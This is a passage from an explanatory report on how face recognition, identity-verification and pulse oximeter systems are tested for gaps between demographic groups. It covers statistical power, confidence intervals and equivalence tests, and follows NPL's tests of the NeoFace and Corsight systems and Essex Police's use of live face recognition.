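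More recent figures show large gaps that an average would hide. In its December 2025 guide, NIST gives results for an Innovatrics algorithm at a threshold with a nominal false match rate of 3 in 100,000. The algorithm falsely matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. The highest of these rates is more than 200 times the lowest. A test that looked at sex, age and country separately would have understated this gap.

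Other algorithms do much better. With one algorithm in NIST's search test, no group's FPIR was more than three times that of Eastern European women. Grother and colleagues compare averaging across algorithms to averaging the temperatures in Montreal and Miami, and NIST avoids it. A buyer should therefore look up the results for the exact algorithm and version in the product. But NIST tests prototypes on its own photographs, so its figures can help narrow the choice but can't replace a test of the finished system.

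### Testing a whole identity check

Someone applying for a government benefit online may have to photograph a driving licence and take a selfie. The system checks that the licence is genuine, that the selfie shows a live person and that the two faces match. Any of these steps could fail more often for one group, and a test of the face-matching algorithm alone would miss problems in the other steps.

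*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five complete products with the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared services for the US government. Between August 2023 and April 2024, 3,991 people completed the study on their own phones. They reported their race, gender, age and skin tone, then photographed their identity document and themselves for each product, in random order. The study didn't tell them whether they had passed. The researchers counted how often each product rejected a genuine person, whatever the reason.

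If each of the 13 groups had an independent 5% chance of looking different by luck, there would be about a 50% chance of at least one false alarm. To allow for this, the researchers drew 1,000 new samples from their own participants, letting the same person appear more than once in a sample. For each sample, they recalculated every group's rejection rate and recorded the largest change. They used a value near the top of those changes as a margin of error around the product's overall rejection rate, and called the product inequitable if any group's rate fell outside that margin.

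| Product (code name) | Genuine people rejected | Range the study treated as equitable | Groups outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0–15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4–22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7–19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander people (rejected less often) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3–21.3% | Black people, and people with darker skin (rejected more often) |
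| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9–61.3% | None |

(The paper gives 63.1% as Hedgehog's upper limit, but its own margin of 8.2 points makes it 61.3%.)

The finding about Dingo is strong because the method makes false alarms unlikely. The products with no groups outside the range are harder to judge. Hedgehog rejected more than half of all genuine users, so its equal treatment of groups is not a good reason to buy it. Marmot could reject 7% of one group and 14% of another without the study counting this as a gap. The researchers also note that small groups widen the margin for every group. The group with the darkest skin had only 576 people, and its rejection rate was close to the upper limit for three other products.

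The results exclude people who gave up partway through. If those people found the technology harder to use, the study underestimated the rejection rates, and it could have missed a gap if one group gave up more often. The results also exclude fraudulent attempts. A product could reject very few people by accepting almost everyone, including impostors, so a buyer would also need error rates for those attempts.

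Testing the whole process shows what users will experience but not which step to fix, because a blurred licence and a face mismatch both count as a rejection. GSA planned to look for demographic trends at each step and to check whether people with newer or more expensive phones had fewer rejections.

### Country of birth and skin tone as substitutes

Testers often don't have the labels they want. NIST has race labels for its mugshots, but for most of its other photographs it knows only where the person was born. For those, it uses country of birth as a proxy for ethnicity, and chooses countries with little recent immigration from other continents. NIST acknowledges that this proxy wouldn't work for France, the UK or the US. A proxy can also combine people who look quite different. NIST's South Asian group includes people born in Afghanistan, India and Myanmar, and the group's average could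 hide a problem that affects people from only one of those countries.

A test can also compare results by skin tone. GSA's participants chose their own shade on the ten-shade Monk scale, and the researchers combined the shades into three bands. Dingo's rejection rate was unusually high both for Black people and for people in the darkest band (shades 7 to 10). Many people were probably in both groups, so the result doesn't establish whether skin tone was the cause.

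A skin-tone label is most useful when testers suspect that the camera is causing a gap, because poor exposure of dark skin can increase false negatives. It is less obviously useful for false positives, which occur mainly because two people's faces are similar. Testers could compare people with similar skin tones but different ancestry to help separate the effects of exposure and facial similarity. Software would assign the labels faster, but Grother and colleagues warn that an algorithm for estimating skin tone could have demographic gaps of its own.

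### Searching for groups that nobody labelled

A team can test only the groups it has thought of, unless it uses software to search for others. If the data are in a table, a program can check many combinations of columns for unusually high error rates. *Divisi* (2025) describes an interactive tool that does this. The method in *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (2026) looks for groups on which two models differ. In one example, a simple model had a 20% error rate for people with no PhD and medium to high capital gains, substantially higher than a more complex model's. Few testers would have listed that group in advance. But these programs can only describe groups using the columns in the data, so they can't report a gap by ethnicity if nobody recorded it.

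"Slice discovery" tools for photographs can work without group labels. They convert each image into a list of numbers, then cluster similar images that the model tends to get wrong. A person looks through each cluster and tries to describe what the images have in common, such as "stop signs in snow".

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people's descriptions of where a model does badly were correct. They ran two slice discovery tools on a model that detects everyday objects, and showed 15 participants the resulting clusters, along with random collections of the model's mistakes for comparison. The participants wrote 180 descriptions. For each one, the researchers found up to 40 other images that fitted it and measured the model's accuracy on them. A description counted as correct only if accuracy was far enough below the average for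 that type of object.

Participants were more likely to be correct when they used the tools than when they looked at random mistakes. But a description that fitted most of the images in a cluster was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted only a few, and different people often described the same cluster differently. One reason a description can fit a cluster and still be wrong is that the tools select for errors. If 18 of 20 images in a cluster show snow, the model may still handle most snowy scenes well, because the images it gets right are mostly outside the cluster. Red-team success rates have a similar problem when nobody counts the harmless answers.

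The study was small and didn't involve demographic groups, so it is only indirect evidence about how well testers would find a gap between, say, older and younger women. Other evaluations provide even weaker evidence. For *HiBug2* (2025), four practitioners all preferred the new tool to an older one on every criterion, but that evaluation didn't measure whether they had found real weaknesses.

Automated searches also produce false alarms because they check so many groups. If a program tests 200 groups that have no real gap, and each has a 5% chance of being flagged by luck, it will flag about ten. Testers should therefore treat the output as a list of suspicions to check on new people. If the program flags women over 60 who wear glasses in a test of a face recognition system, the team should recruit new women who fit that description, along with older women without glasses and older men with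 glasses, and run the same face searches for all three groups at the threshold the team plans to use.

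## How large a test must be, and what a finding of no difference means

A team checking whether a system fails women over 60 more often needs to recruit enough of them to detect a gap. If it recruits too few, it will probably find no significant difference even if there is a gap, and someone may then report that the system works equally well for everyone.

### Significance, power and confidence intervals

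Suppose testers run 1,000 searches for each of two groups, and the system makes 10 errors in the first group and 20 in the second. The error rates are 1% and 2%, but the difference may be due to chance. To check, testers calculate a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if both groups had the same underlying error rate. Here it is about 7%. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 5%, so this result is not significant.

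A finding of no difference doesn't mean the error rates are the same. Statistical power is the probability that a test of a given size will detect a gap of a given size if the gap exists. With 1,000 searches per group, the power to detect a gap between error rates of 1% and 2% is only about 45%, so testers would miss it more than half the time.

A 95% confidence interval is more informative. It is a range of values for the true gap, calculated by a method that would capture the true gap in about 95% of repeated tests. In this example, it runs from about −0.1 to 2.1 percentage points. The results are compatible with no gap, but also with one twice as large as the testers observed. If the testers report only "no significant difference", they leave out the second possibility.

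### Calculating the sample size

To compare two error rates, p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of independent trials needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. For error rates of 1% and 2%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.01², or about 2,300. For 90% power, testers would replace 0.84 with 1.28 and need about 3,100.

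| Error rates to tell apart | Independent trials per group |
|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 100 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.017% and 0.034% | 138,000 |

A small test can find a very large gap, but when errors are rare, the test must be enormous. In each of the last three rows, testers would expect about 23 errors in one group and 47 in the other. Readers can therefore quickly check any published test by counting its errors. If there were only a handful, the test probably had little chance of detecting a twofold gap, however many trials the testers ran.

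If a test of n independent trials produces no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing no errors. For the 299 failure-free tries in the red-teaming example, this upper limit is about 1%.

### Repeated photographs of the same person

The formula assumes that the result of one trial doesn't help to predict the result of another. Trials that use photographs of the same person don't meet this condition, since someone who resembles a person in the database may be falsely matched repeatedly.

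The effect was large in NPL's test of the Cognitec software. At a face-match threshold of 0.80, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for Black women was 9.9%, with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. The standard error is how far an estimate typically falls from the true value by chance, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

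The standard error for n independent searches is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 2.6 points when n is about 130. NPL ran roughly 590 searches for the 60 Black women among its 401 volunteers, if they had an average number of photographs each, but those searches provided only about as much information as 130 independent ones. Treating all 590 as independent would give a confidence interval of about 7% to 12% for the FPIR, when it should be about 5% to 15%.

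More photographs of the same women would not have helped much. If each person has m photographs, and the results for the same person have a correlation of ρ, dividing the number of searches by 1 + (m − 1)ρ gives the equivalent number of independent searches. For Black women in this test, ρ is about 0.4. Even hundreds of photographs of each woman would have raised the equivalent number of independent searches only from 130 to about 150, while recruiting another 60 women would have doubled it.

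The test was still large enough to find a gap between Black women and Black men, whose FPIR was 0.4%. The 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about 4 to 15 percentage points, and even a 4-point gap is serious.

### The NeoFace test

In 2022 NPL tested NEC's NeoFace, which the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police used to scan people in the street and compare them with a watchlist. Volunteers mingled with the crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff and walked past the cameras about 4,000 times in total (Mansfield, 2023, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*). NPL later compared the video with a watchlist of about 178,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers from each combination of sex and ethnicity.

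The table shows how many volunteers had at least one false positive at each threshold.

| Face-match threshold | FPIR | Asian people | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.00% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.30% | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 0.48% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 1.15% | 8 | 22 | 3 |
| Share of all walks | | 26% | 29% | 45% |

At a threshold of 0.56, about one in five Black volunteers had a false positive, compared with about one in 57 White volunteers, and Mansfield reported that the imbalance was statistically significant. At 0.60, the software's default threshold, only seven people had false positives. Mansfield described the imbalance there as not statistically significant and the system's false positive identification rate as equitable by gender, ethnicity and age.

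Seven people with false positives are too few to reveal anything but an extreme imbalance. If three equally large groups faced the same risk of a false positive, one group would have at least five of the seven people about 14% of the time. A split of five, one and one would therefore not be significant, even though one group had five times as many as either of the others. The result would be significant only if one group had six or seven of them, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

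The groups in the NPL test were not equally large, which makes the finding on ethnicity doubtful. White volunteers made 45% of the walks, but none of the seven people was White. If everyone had faced the same risk, the chance of that would have been 0.55⁷, or about 1.5%. An exact test comparing all three ethnic groups gives a p-value of about 1.7%, which is below NPL's 5% limit.

The age figures are even harder to explain by chance. All seven people were aged 21 to 30, a group that made 26% of the walks. If the risk were the same at every age, all seven would fall in the same age group, out of NPL's four, in only about one in 4,000 tests.

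These calculations count each person once, although the seven people had 12 false positives between them. A test based on each person's error rate could give a different answer. Mansfield used a test of that kind for missed matches but gave no p-value for false positives at 0.60. The ethnicity result is fairly weak evidence by itself, because it is one of several comparisons, but it fits the pattern at lower thresholds. Raising the threshold made false positives rarer, but the results don't show that the groups' risks became equal.

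NPL sensibly made gaps easier to detect by using a test watchlist nearly 20 times as long as any the police had used, which produced far more false positives. For a more realistic watchlist of 10,000 photographs, Mansfield estimated an overall FPIR of 0.017%, or one in 6,000. Detecting a twofold difference in FPIR between two groups would require 138,000 independent walks per group at that rate, compared with about 7,800 at the actual test's rate of 0.30%.

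But each ethnic group made only about 1,000 to 1,800 walks. With 1,100 independent walks per group, testers would have about a one-in-five chance of detecting a doubling from 0.30%. For an 80% chance, they would need a gap of nearly five to one, and a larger gap once they allowed for repeated walks by the same people.

### When "not significant" counts as equitable

Under the criteria Mansfield gave, NPL would consider the system equitable if the groups had identical results, if the differences were statistically insignificant, or if the differences had practically no consequences in use. NPL used the same criteria in its 2025 test of the Cognitec software.

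If a system passes whenever testers find no statistically significant difference between groups, a weak test is easier to pass than a strong one. If testers recruited only two people from each group, almost every system would pass.

At a threshold of 0.60, NeoFace recognised Black women on 83% of their walks and everyone else on 90%. The p-value was 5.1%, just above the 5% limit for significance, so NPL called the system equitable. Calculated from the averages and spreads that Mansfield reports, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0 to 14 percentage points. If the true gap were 7 points, a test of this size would detect it only about half the time.

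The system also recognised 84% of volunteers aged 20 or under, compared with 90% of older ones. Mansfield attributes some of this gap to shorter volunteers being hidden from the cameras on the busiest day. The age gap was smaller than the gap for Black women but was statistically significant, largely because the test included more young people than Black women. Under NPL's criterion, a larger gap can be acceptable simply because fewer people from the affected group took part.

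Identical results across groups can be misleading too. NPL also tested NeoFace on still photographs, where it ranked the right person first in every search. Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* describes this as "no demographic performance variation". Sixty Black women accounted for roughly 600 of the 4,000 or so searches. If those searches were independent, the miss rate for Black women could still be as high as 0.5%. If each woman's photographs all gave the same result, the effective sample would be only 60, and the miss rate could be as high as 5%.

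### The dispute over the NeoFace results

The Metropolitan Police continued to use the system, citing the lack of a statistically significant bias at 0.60 or above. According to Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*, the criminologist Pete Fussey argued that the sample was too small for such decisive conclusions, which depended on "just seven false matches" from a system that had analysed millions of faces. His criticism is sound, although there were 12 false positives, from seven people.

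The best argument for the laboratory and the police is that, at high thresholds, false alerts are too rare for differences between groups to matter much. If one group's false positive rate is 0.01% and another's is 0.04%, the second group has three more false alerts for every 10,000 people who walk past. Mansfield also reported the imbalance at lower thresholds and warned that any increase in false alerts would probably affect Black and Asian people disproportionately. NPL therefore recommended a threshold of at least 0.60 where possible.

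Later use supports the claim that false alerts are rare. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3 million faces and had 10 false alerts, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Officers did not stop four of the people wrongly flagged and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each.

But eight of the ten people were Black, and the force again said that the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on what share of the people who passed the cameras were Black. If half were Black and everyone faced the same risk of a false alert, at least eight of the ten false alerts would involve Black people about 5% of the time. If a third were Black, the figure would be about 0.3%. The force therefore needs data on the make-up of the crowds to support its claim. Even a clear imbalance wouldn't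 prove that the algorithm was less accurate for Black people, because the make-up of the watchlist also affects who gets false alerts.

The conclusion about high thresholds also doesn't apply to earlier deployments at lower ones. Mansfield told MPs that the system was biased against Black people at low thresholds but that, as far as Mansfield knew, the police had not used them (Biometric Update, *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*). Researchers welcomed the test but pointed out that the force's ten trials between 2016 and 2019 had used a threshold of 0.55 (Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, *Greater public understanding and oversight still required over police use*, 2023). The trials used older versions of the software, so NPL's figures can't establish how large the gap was at the time, but nobody had published a test of this kind before the trials.

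How a test's finding is worded can affect whether a police force keeps using its cameras. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that Essex Police had two conflicting tests and paused its live face recognition after one found that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black people.

### What to ask for instead

A buyer should ask for a confidence interval for each important gap and decide on the largest acceptable gap before anyone sees the results. Testers can then use an equivalence test, which a system passes only if the whole interval is within the limit. A small test produces a wide interval, which makes passing harder.

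For example, a police force might decide that the system's recognition rates for any two groups must differ by no more than 5 percentage points.

| 95% confidence interval for the gap | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 points | The gap is acceptable |
| 7 to 12 points | The gap is too large |
| 0 to 14 points | The test was too small to decide |

The last row is roughly the NeoFace result for Black women. NPL called it equitable, but if the limit were 5 points, the force would not know whether the gap was acceptable. It would have to run a larger test or decide whether to use the system without that information.

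An equivalence test needs its own sample-size calculation. If both groups have a true error rate of 1% and the largest acceptable gap is 1 percentage point, about 2,100 independent trials per group give an 80% chance of passing. An acceptable gap of half a point requires four times as many trials.

The limit has to suit how common the error is. A limit of 1 percentage point would be useless for false alerts that occur 0.017% of the time, because one group's rate could be 50 times another's and still pass. A force could instead set a maximum ratio between groups, a maximum rate for every group, or both. A maximum rate of one in 10,000, for instance, would let testers check the claim that false alerts are too rare to matter.

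Testers also need to decide how to handle the false alarms that come from making many comparisons. In 2023 Mansfield acknowledged the problem but did not correct for it, explaining that doing so would increase the chance of missing a real gap. NPL's 2025 report called such corrections "not needed".

One simple method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. NPL's main comparisons of false positives in the Cognitec test produced six p-values, so the threshold for each would be about 0.8%. The differences by ethnicity, by age, and between Black women and Black men would still be significant, but the overall difference between women and men, with a p-value of 2.5%, would not.

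This correction helps testers decide which apparent gaps to believe. But if "not significant" counts as equitable, the correction makes it easier for a system to pass. An equivalence test avoids this if the system has to pass for every pair of groups, since each extra comparison gives the system another chance to fail. Testers should still choose the groups in advance, so that nobody can leave out a comparison after seeing the result.

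### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in someone's blood by shining light through the skin. Researchers first reported nearly 40 years ago that these devices could perform poorly on darker skin, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. In 2013 the FDA, the US medical device regulator, recommended that manufacturers test a new oximeter on at least ten healthy people and compare at least 200 readings with blood samples. It also recommended that at least two of the people, or 15% of the group if that was more, have dark skin.

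Two hundred readings from ten people are only 20 readings each. If the device's average error typically varies by about 1.5 points from person to person, the margin of error on the gap between two dark-skinned people and eight others is more than 2 points either way. Taking many more readings from the same ten people would barely reduce that margin.

The guidance also set no limit on the gap between groups. It measured accuracy by root mean square error, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large errors, and the typical limit for a finger clip was 3 points. A device with an error of 2 points for eight light-skinned people and 4.5 points for two dark-skinned people would have an overall error of 2.7 points and pass.

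Manufacturers didn't have to follow the recommendation, and many may not have. Researchers led by a team at Johns Hopkins searched the FDA's summaries of cleared oximeters for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour. According to Sleep Review, 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained at least one of the terms, up from 4.1% before the 2013 guidance. A manufacturer could have tested people with dark skin without mentioning it in the summary, so we can't tell from these figures how many skipped the test.

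In 2022 an FDA advisory panel concluded that prescription oximeters performed differently in patients with dark skin and that this increased their risk. The panel thought that other factors, such as poor blood flow, explained some of the difference. The laboratory tests used healthy volunteers, so even a much larger test of the same kind could have missed a problem that mainly affected ill people.

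The FDA first proposed increasing the minimum to 24 people and 480 pairs of readings, according to Healio (2024). A year later, the FDA's draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), raised the proposed minimum to 150 people and 3,000 pairs. At least a quarter of the participants would come from each of three bands on the Monk skin-tone scale, so the darkest band would include at least 38 people instead of two. Men and women would each make up at least 40% of every band.

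The draft also limits how much a device's average error can differ between any two skin-tone bands. The difference must be less than 3.5 points when blood oxygen is between 70% and 85%, and less than 1.5 points when it is above 85%. Manufacturers would have to show this with a 95% confidence interval or an equivalent statistical test. At the higher oxygen levels, a device with a measured gap of 1 point would pass if the interval ran from 0.7 to 1.3 points, but fail if it ran from 0.4 to 1.6, because the upper end would exceed the limit.

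This is much better than looking for a significant difference among ten people, but it could still miss some gaps. The limits apply to average error, so readings that are too high can cancel out readings that are too low. A device could have the same average error in every band but much more erratic readings for people with dark skin. The draft limits the overall size of errors for all participants together, but not for each band.

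The new recommendations have not taken effect. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that in October 2026 the FDA included the final version among its second-tier priorities for fiscal year 2027, which it will publish if resources permit. Until the FDA publishes the final version, a manufacturer can still follow the 2013 guidance by testing ten people, two of them with dark skin.

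## Two British police systems followed from review to use

British police forces, like oximeter makers, have had considerable freedom to decide how they test their equipment. In *Equality impact assessment*, Jennings (2026) explains that there was no agreed national standard for live face recognition when Essex Police chose its system, and no approved or compulsory test until very recently. Each force had to ask its supplier what tests others had run and judge whether they were good enough. Jennings, who wrote the assessment, is also the detective superintendent who authorises the force's deployments.

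Essex Police mounts its cameras on marked vans. The software compares passers-by with a watchlist that officers draw up for each deployment. These watchlists average about 2,000 people. The algorithm comes from Corsight, an Israeli company.

### What the ethics committees asked

Essex Police consulted its independent data ethics committee in July 2023, a year before the first regular deployment. Members broadly supported the idea and advised the force to be clear about what the system is for and open with the public. In October an advisory group discussed whether the cameras would take resources away from local policing, where the data came from and whether masks would affect the software. An ethics review in December noted public support for a pilot, and another in July 2024 concluded that the force's plans were necessary and proportionate.

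The question about masks was the closest anyone came to asking about error rates. Jennings's summaries of these four meetings don't mention a request for results by ethnicity, sex or age, though the summaries are short and members may have said more. In minutes that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained, one member asked how the cameras might affect protests and community events. The officer present replied "that's a pretty good point, actually" and made a note. But the force's equality impact assessment did not mention protests or community events, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment*.

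The committee gave more specific advice once it had figures. In December 2025, when the force had already scanned more than 2.5 million faces, the committee told it to weigh the results of two outside tests and to make sure that testing suited the population of Essex.

### A threshold from another company's test

In the version of the assessment that Big Brother Watch obtained, Essex Police promised to set the face-match threshold "at 0.6 or above" because false positives were equitable across demographic groups at that level. That finding came from NPL's test of NEC's NeoFace, a system the force didn't use.

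Each company's algorithm has its own scale of similarity scores, so a score of 0.6 on one may not be equivalent to 0.6 on another. NPL later ran Corsight's software on the same footage it had used for NeoFace, with a watchlist of almost the same size. At 0.60, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 0.30% for NeoFace and 0.05% for Corsight. The borrowed threshold turned out to be stricter on Corsight's software, but nobody at Essex could have known that in advance. Essex didn't use that threshold. According to Jennings, it used 0.55, which Corsight's software displays as 55, at every deployment.

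The force had also tested the system itself, using police officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities over two days in July 2024. There were no false positives at a threshold of 0.45. Jennings doesn't say how many officers took part. Based on NPL's later results, the expected rate at that threshold is about one false alert in 8,300 walks past the system with a watchlist of 1,800. Even if the officers had walked past 500 times, the chance of any false alert would have been only about 6%, so a test of that size would have been very unlikely to show a difference between groups.

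In January 2025 the force confirmed that it had not carried out or commissioned any "formal or detailed" testing. It told Computer Weekly that its contract required the supplier to ensure sufficient testing, but under the Bridges ruling a force can't delegate its equality duty to a supplier. Karen Yeung, a professor of law and computer science at the University of Birmingham, called the assessment "clearly inadequate" and the product of cutting and pasting.

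### The supplier's "bias differential"

The most precise evidence in the assessment was a "bias differential" of 0.0006 for Corsight_003, an algorithm that Corsight submitted to NIST in 2022. The supplier said this was the lowest of any algorithm NIST had tested. Jennings later gave the false match rates (FMRs) behind the figure, which were 0.0011 for Black women, 0.0010 for White men, 0.0007 for Black men and 0.0005 for White women.

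The differential is the highest rate minus the lowest, but the algorithm falsely matched Black women, who had the highest rate, 2.2 times as often as White women, who had the lowest. Jennings describes the difference as "just 6 in 10,000 comparisons" and treats a value closer to zero as fairer. But the system makes about 2,000 comparisons for every face that passes. If it compared each face separately with 2,000 people at these rates, it would give a false alert for 89% of Black women and 63% of White women.

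Essex has had very few false alerts, so its system must run at a much stricter setting than the one used to measure these rates. The rates therefore couldn't show how evenly the software would treat people at the setting Essex planned to use. Jennings also doesn't establish that Corsight_003 is the same version as Apollo 4, NPL's name for the software in the vans.

Computer Weekly found nothing on NIST's website to support the figure of 0.0006 or the claim that it was the lowest. On another NIST measure, the ratio of the highest group false match rate to the lowest, Corsight's algorithm scored 113. At least 21 algorithms did better, and the best, from Idemia, scored 5. This measure also accounts for age, unlike the supplier's four groups.

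The figures 0.0006 and 113 could both be correct, because 0.0006 is a difference and 113 is a ratio. If the lowest false match rate were one in a million and the highest were 113 in a million, the ratio would be 113 but the difference would be only 0.000112, less than a fifth of the figure Essex quoted.

Corsight called Computer Weekly's facts "partial, manipulated and misleading" and said NIST and others had proved its algorithms the least biased in the industry by gender and ethnicity. It did not say which facts were wrong or where the 0.0006 figure came from. Leaving age out of the comparison might explain part of the disagreement, but a buyer would need to see the data to know.

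The assessment also cited a test by the US Department of Homeland Security in which Corsight's algorithm identified over 99.3% of people in every skin-tone group. Big Brother Watch pointed out that the test covered bias in correct identifications, not in false positives. Corsight had advertised itself as "ranked #1" in that test, but the department responded that it did not know what the claim referred to.

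### The first year on the street

Regular deployments began in August 2024. On 19 October, in Southend, the system scanned 39,401 faces against a watchlist of 1,322 people and gave five alerts. One was false, and an officer approached the wrong person. The force traced the error to a low-resolution thumbnail on the watchlist.

Officers then replayed the footage at a threshold of 0.40. The system picked out the original five people and four more who appeared to be on the watchlist, although the officers couldn't be sure. The force took this as reassurance that there were "no issues with the software". But if the four new identifications were right, the system had originally missed four of the eight wanted people it could have found. Eight people are too few to estimate a rate, but the result was a reason to measure how often the system missed people, and whom it missed.

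By May 2025 the force had scanned 1.7 million faces and reported one false positive. Three more followed in nine days that August. One involved a very low-quality watchlist photograph, and another scored 55.19, barely above the threshold. The third involved a side-on photograph of a missing child and scored 75.46.

That last score is worrying because no false alert in NPL's test scored above 61, even with a watchlist of 180,000. NPL used clear, front-facing photographs for its watchlist, so its test couldn't reveal errors caused by poor photographs. After the August alerts, Corsight and the force set a minimum size for faces on the watchlist. This should keep out thumbnails, but it wouldn't stop a large, clear photograph taken in profile from causing the same mistake.

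### Two tests of the same software

University of Cambridge researchers tested the system during a live deployment in Chelmsford. NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports a test on replayed footage that NPL had collected for its NeoFace test. The force published both sets of results in March 2026.

| | Cambridge field test | NPL replay test |
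|---|---|---|
| Filmed | February 2025, Chelmsford | July and August 2022, London and Cardiff |
| Volunteers | 188 | 401 |
| Watchlist members identified at 55 | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| Identification by ethnicity | Black people identified significantly more often | No significant difference |
| False positives | Six people, four of them Black | Seven alerts at 55, from three people |

Accounts differ on the size of the gap the Cambridge researchers found. Jennings reports that if 100 Black people and 100 White people pass the cameras, the system correctly identifies 10 more of the Black people. According to GB News (2026), Black people were 27% more likely to be identified than all other ethnic groups. Both may be right, because the first figure is a percentage-point difference from White people and the second is a relative increase over everyone else. Black people accounted for 23.8% of the observations,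 according to Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*. If they made up the same share of the people the system should have identified, a 27% higher rate would mean it identified about 60% of Black participants and 48% of the others.

Differences in test conditions could explain why NPL reached a different conclusion. NPL filmed on bright summer days and compared each volunteer with a good photograph taken the same day, whereas the Cambridge actors walked past Essex's own cameras in winter. Even within NPL's test, the identification rate varied with conditions, from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another in Piccadilly Circus, a statistically significant difference.

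When a system finds nearly everyone, there is also less room for a gap between groups. In NPL's test, the software identified 90.8% of Black volunteers and 87.6% of White volunteers, a difference of only 3.2 percentage points. But it missed 9.2% of Black volunteers and 12.4% of White volunteers, so it missed White volunteers about a third more often. On the rough figures for the Cambridge test, the system also missed other participants about a third more often than Black participants. The two tests may therefore have found a similar pattern, which was easier to detect in the Cambridge test because the system missed half of the participants.

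NPL's results contain stronger evidence of a gap than its conclusion suggests. Comparing all six combinations of sex and ethnicity at once gave a p-value of 15%. The largest difference was between Black men, at 94.3%, and White men, at 86.5%. Comparing those two groups using NPL's standard errors gives a p-value of about 0.2% and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 13 points. Picking the largest of 15 possible gaps exaggerates the evidence, but the p-value stays below 5% after a Bonferroni correction for all 15.

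This doesn't prove that the algorithm recognises Black men's faces more easily, because more Black volunteers attended on the day in Piccadilly Circus when the system did best. NPL acknowledges that this contributed to the differences between groups. The statistical significance of the Cambridge result depends on how the researchers allowed for repeated walks by the same person, since the 188 actors provided 2,251 observations, about 12 each.

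### What the tests found about false alerts

In *Live Facial Recognition*, Essex Police says that neither study found evidence that the algorithm "disproportionately or excessively" misidentifies people. Both tests produced very few false positives, so the statement is true of excessive errors, but it is too strong about disproportionate ones.

The Cambridge researchers wrote that the imbalance among the six people misidentified was "unlikely to be due to chance alone", although they called the finding suggestive rather than conclusive. If everyone had faced the same risk, there would have been about a 3% chance that at least four of the six were Black. Some of the misidentifications may have occurred at thresholds below 55. If so, the force's statement could still be right about the setting it uses.

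At a threshold of 55, NPL recorded only seven false alerts, and its rates imply that five came from one Black woman. That is too little evidence to compare groups. At 50, the differences between groups were statistically significant, and Black women had the highest false alert rate. NPL's results, with a watchlist of 180,000, show what the force gains and loses by moving the threshold.

| Face-match threshold | Black men identified | White men identified | False alerts, Black women | False alerts, White women |
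|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 99% | 94% | 10.2% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 96% | 89% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| 55 | 94% | 86% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 60 | 92% | 83% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Raising the threshold reduces false alerts for Black women but widens the gap in correct identifications between Black men and White men. No setting in the table removes both gaps. Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser, advised against a threshold above 55, where the system would miss more offenders, or below 50 except in exceptional circumstances. He thought 51 was possible, but the 1.7% gain in identifications might not be worth the extra false alerts. Essex kept the threshold at 55.

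False alerts should be far rarer than in the table because Essex's watchlists are much smaller. NPL estimates one false alert per 57,000 passers-by with a watchlist of 1,800 and a threshold of 55, which is well within the limit of one in 1,000 suggested in national police guidance.

### Who is affected when a system finds more Black people

A false alert harms a passer-by who isn't on the watchlist, whereas a higher true positive identification rate (TPIR) affects only people who are on it. Whether it harms them depends on why they were listed. Matt Bland, a criminologist and one of the Cambridge researchers, told Wilding and Booth that an offender's chances of being identified "are greater if you're Black".

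Suppose 100 Black and 100 White people wanted for the same offence walk past, and the system finds 60 of the Black people and 50 of the White people. The ten extra Black people have no right to escape arrest, but the police are still enforcing the law more strictly against Black people than White people. Essex's watchlists can also include missing people at risk of harm, and the same gap would make the system more likely to overlook a missing White child than a missing Black child.

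After receiving the Cambridge results, Essex Police reviewed its earlier deployments and found no disparity between groups following an alert, an intervention or an arrest. That check couldn't have found this gap because people the system misses never trigger an alert. To find it, the force would need to know how many people from each group on the watchlist had walked past, which is only possible in a test with volunteers. Essex Police says it doesn't routinely collect demographic data on its watchlists, so it also can't compare the demographics of the people who trigger alerts with those of the people it is looking for.

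### Why deployments stopped, and when they resumed

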